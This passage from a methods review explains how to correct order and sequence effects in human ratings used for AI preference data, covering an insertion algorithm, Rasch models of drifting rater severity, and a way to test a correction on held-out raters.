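Wang and Pananjady's algorithm inverts that rule. It multiplies each score by t + 1, rounds the result to the nearest possible rank, and inserts the response at that rank in a list. Suppose a participant rates five responses 55, 62, 78, 76 and 38 out of 100.

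| Position | Response | Score × (t + 1) | Rank so far | List from worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.55 × 2 = 1.10 | 1 | A |
| 2 | B | 0.62 × 3 = 1.86 | 2 | A, B |
| 3 | C | 0.78 × 4 = 3.12 | 3 | A, B, C |
| 4 | D | 0.76 × 5 = 3.80 | 4 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | E | 0.38 × 6 = 2.28 | 2 | A, E, B, C, D |

The raw ratings rank C first and E last. The algorithm ranks A last because the participant gave it a 55 before having anything to compare it with, whereas E's 38 places it second from the bottom of the five. The algorithm also ranks D above C, because a rating of 76 for the fourth response is consistent with it being the best so far.

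Under the rule, A's own rating gives no information about its quality. Later ratings are informative because they show how each new response compares with A and the others.

Wang and Pananjady prove that the algorithm's list is the ranking whose predicted scores have the smallest squared error from the actual scores. Each predicted score depends only on a response's rank among the responses rated so far, so the algorithm can choose each of these ranks separately. It therefore doesn't have to check every possible order, which would be infeasible because 40 responses have about 8 × 10⁴⁷ of them.

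### What the algorithm guarantees

If participants follow the rule exactly, the algorithm always recovers the true order. Ranking by the raw ratings may not, and for some orders it gets a fixed share of all comparisons wrong, no matter how long the session is.

Wang and Pananjady assume that responses come in random order and that each score, on a scale from 0 to 1, has noise of at most δ. They prove that their method then misplaces the average response by at most a constant times δ, as a share of the list, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For any single position, the error is at most a constant times δ log n, where n is the number of responses. Raw ratings have no such guarantee at the start of a session. If the first response always gets about 50 out of 100, it lands in the middle of the ranking whatever its quality and misses its true place by a quarter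 of the list on average, or ten places in a session of 40.

In their simulations, the algorithm was more accurate than the raw ratings with 20 to 500 items, especially at the position where error was largest. The algorithm's own largest error came around the sixth item rather than the first. Its advantage was clearest when noise was low, and ratings of AI responses may be noisier than any the simulations tested. The noisiest simulation used errors spread evenly between −20 and +20 points, a standard deviation of about 12. The running example assumes a standard deviation of 15, and the text ratings collected by Broukhim and colleagues suggest about 22.

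### When insertion makes things worse

Wang and Pananjady also tested the algorithm on real ratings of circles. When they used all 120 orders of five circles, the raw ratings did well and the algorithm overcorrected. The algorithm did better in the experiment built around a reversal. An ordinary shuffled session is more like the first experiment, so the first result is the better guide for preference data.

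The overcorrection arises because people have prior experience before they rate the first item. The algorithm can treat this experience as n₀ items already in the list, as in the earlier estimate for practice items, and multiply each score by n₀ + t + 1. A larger n₀ means a smaller correction. In the experiment with ten circles, the algorithm did badly with n₀ = 0 but did better than the raw ratings with n₀ = 5 or 10.

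The choice of n₀ can decide a preference label. With n₀ = 5, the five ratings in the table give the order E, A, B, C, D, so A now beats E. Wang and Pananjady suggest choosing n₀ so that the corrected rankings of two people who saw the same sequence agree as closely as possible, but they leave the details for later work. People who use chatbots every day probably have a large n₀, which leaves the algorithm little to correct.

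The algorithm fails more seriously when participants rate mostly in the upper half of the scale. Suppose someone rates every response between 60 and 90, and gives the 20th response a 60, their lowest rating so far. The algorithm calculates a score of 0.60 × 21 = 12.6 and inserts the response 13th from the bottom, above 12 responses that the participant rated higher. This is likely when ratings average in the 70s, as they did for Broukhim and colleagues' participants. The circle experiments avoided the problem by asking people where each circle stood in the whole set, but rating sessions normally ask how good a response is.

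Wang and Pananjady recommend the algorithm only as an auxiliary tool. A team could use it to flag pairs in which one response was rated very early and the corrected order differs from the raw one, then ask another person to judge those pairs. Replacing the labels automatically would be hard to justify.

### Severity that changes over time

Educational testing has a longer tradition of correcting for raters. The many-facet Rasch model estimates the quality of each piece of work and the severity of each rater together. In the version of Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, severity can change between rating periods, and the log-odds of giving a score rather than the one just below it are

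1.7 × (quality − severity in this period − difficulty of that step).

If quality exceeds severity plus step difficulty by 0.5, the rater chooses the higher of the two scores 70% of the time. If severity then rises by 0.5, the figure falls to 50%.

Older versions estimate a rater's severity in each period separately, ignoring that someone who was strict this morning will probably still be strict this afternoon. Uto assumes that severity in one period equals severity in the previous period plus a random change, and estimates how large such changes tend to be for each rater. A few unusually low scores then move the estimate less than they would if each period were estimated separately. He reports that this made the severity estimates more accurate.

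In this model, a period is an hour, a day or a whole session in which a rater scores many pieces of work. A session of 40 responses could be split into four periods of ten. But if each rating has 15 points of noise, ten ratings give a rater's severity only to within about 5 points, even if the team knows each response's exact quality. Drift of that size within half an hour would be unusual, so the model suits people who rate for days or weeks.

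A model of slowly changing severity has no term for the previous item, so if an excellent response lowers only the next rating, the model treats the drop as noise. A shift in severity also cannot describe early caution, which lowers ratings of good responses and raises ratings of bad ones.

### Adding the previous item to a Rasch model

*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) models two sequence effects. Each rater's severity can depend on the quality of the previous item, and discrimination, meaning how strongly ratings respond to differences in quality, can change with an item's position in the sequence.

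In a test of the model, 100 people each smelled ten odors and rated how pleasant, warm, familiar and edible they were. Discrimination, or how sharply the ratings separated the odors, averaged about 1. It rose from 0.86 at the first odor to a peak of about 1.10 around the eighth or ninth, so it was roughly a fifth lower at the start than at the peak. This fits with people needing several items to settle into the scale.

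The effects of the previous odor were much less clear. Some raters had very large estimated effects, but the 95% intervals included zero, as expected with only nine transitions per person. The model also leaves out the previous rating, so a pull toward the previous rating and a push away from the previous odor could cancel out, as they did for faces.

Letting people react differently to particular odors lowered the model's score by about 1,500 on a standard measure of how well it should predict new ratings, where lower is better. Adding the sequence terms lowered the score by only another 14. Mozer and colleagues likewise gained less from removing sequence effects than from removing overall bias.

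Mignemi and colleagues assume that discrimination changes over time in the same way for all raters, and say that estimating a separate curve for each person would require many more items and subjects. They also say that sudden lapses are a problem for their smooth curve.

### What each method needs

| Method | Data it needs | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on the previous item | Several raters per response, each with a separate random order | Average contrast, assimilation and drift |
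| Conditional random field (2010) | True values for a set of training items | Overall bias and short-range sequence effects |
| Insertion algorithm | One complete session and an estimate of n₀ | Unsettled standards at the start |
| Rasch model with changing severity | Many ratings per person in each period, with responses shared between people | Each person's drift over hours or days |
| Rasch model with a previous-item term | The same sharing, the full order, and preferably several scales per response | Carryover and changing discrimination |

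Many preference datasets meet none of these requirements. When each response has only one rating, as in PRISM, a regression can't separate the response's quality from the effect of its context. A reward model's score could serve as an estimate of quality, but the reward model's errors would then carry over into the corrected ratings.

A team also should not borrow a coefficient from another study. Suppose it applies the pull of 0.2 from the face experiments to raters whose true pull is 0.03. If two adjacent answers are both 20 points above average, the correction subtracts 4 points from the second when it should subtract 0.6. The second answer's score is then 3.4 points too low, a larger error than the original 0.6 points. Showing each answer first to half the raters would keep this error from favoring either answer, but it would also do the same for the original effect without any correction.

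A team can test its correction before relying on it. The team estimates the coefficients from half the participants, corrects the ratings of the other half, and compares each corrected rating with the average rating other people gave the same response. If the corrected ratings are no closer to that average than the raw ones, the team should keep the raw ratings. It should run the same test on preference labels, since a correction can bring ratings closer to the average without changing which response is preferred.

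No published study appears to have done this with people's ratings of AI responses. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* gave each annotator a separate random order, so its scores would allow a similar test on whole documents. Broukhim and colleagues' public data are better suited to it. Their text experiment has about nine ratings of each response and roughly 1,800 transitions from one response to the next, which would give the coefficient on the previous rating a standard error of about 0.02. That is precise enough to detect a coefficient of 0.1, but not one of 0.03.
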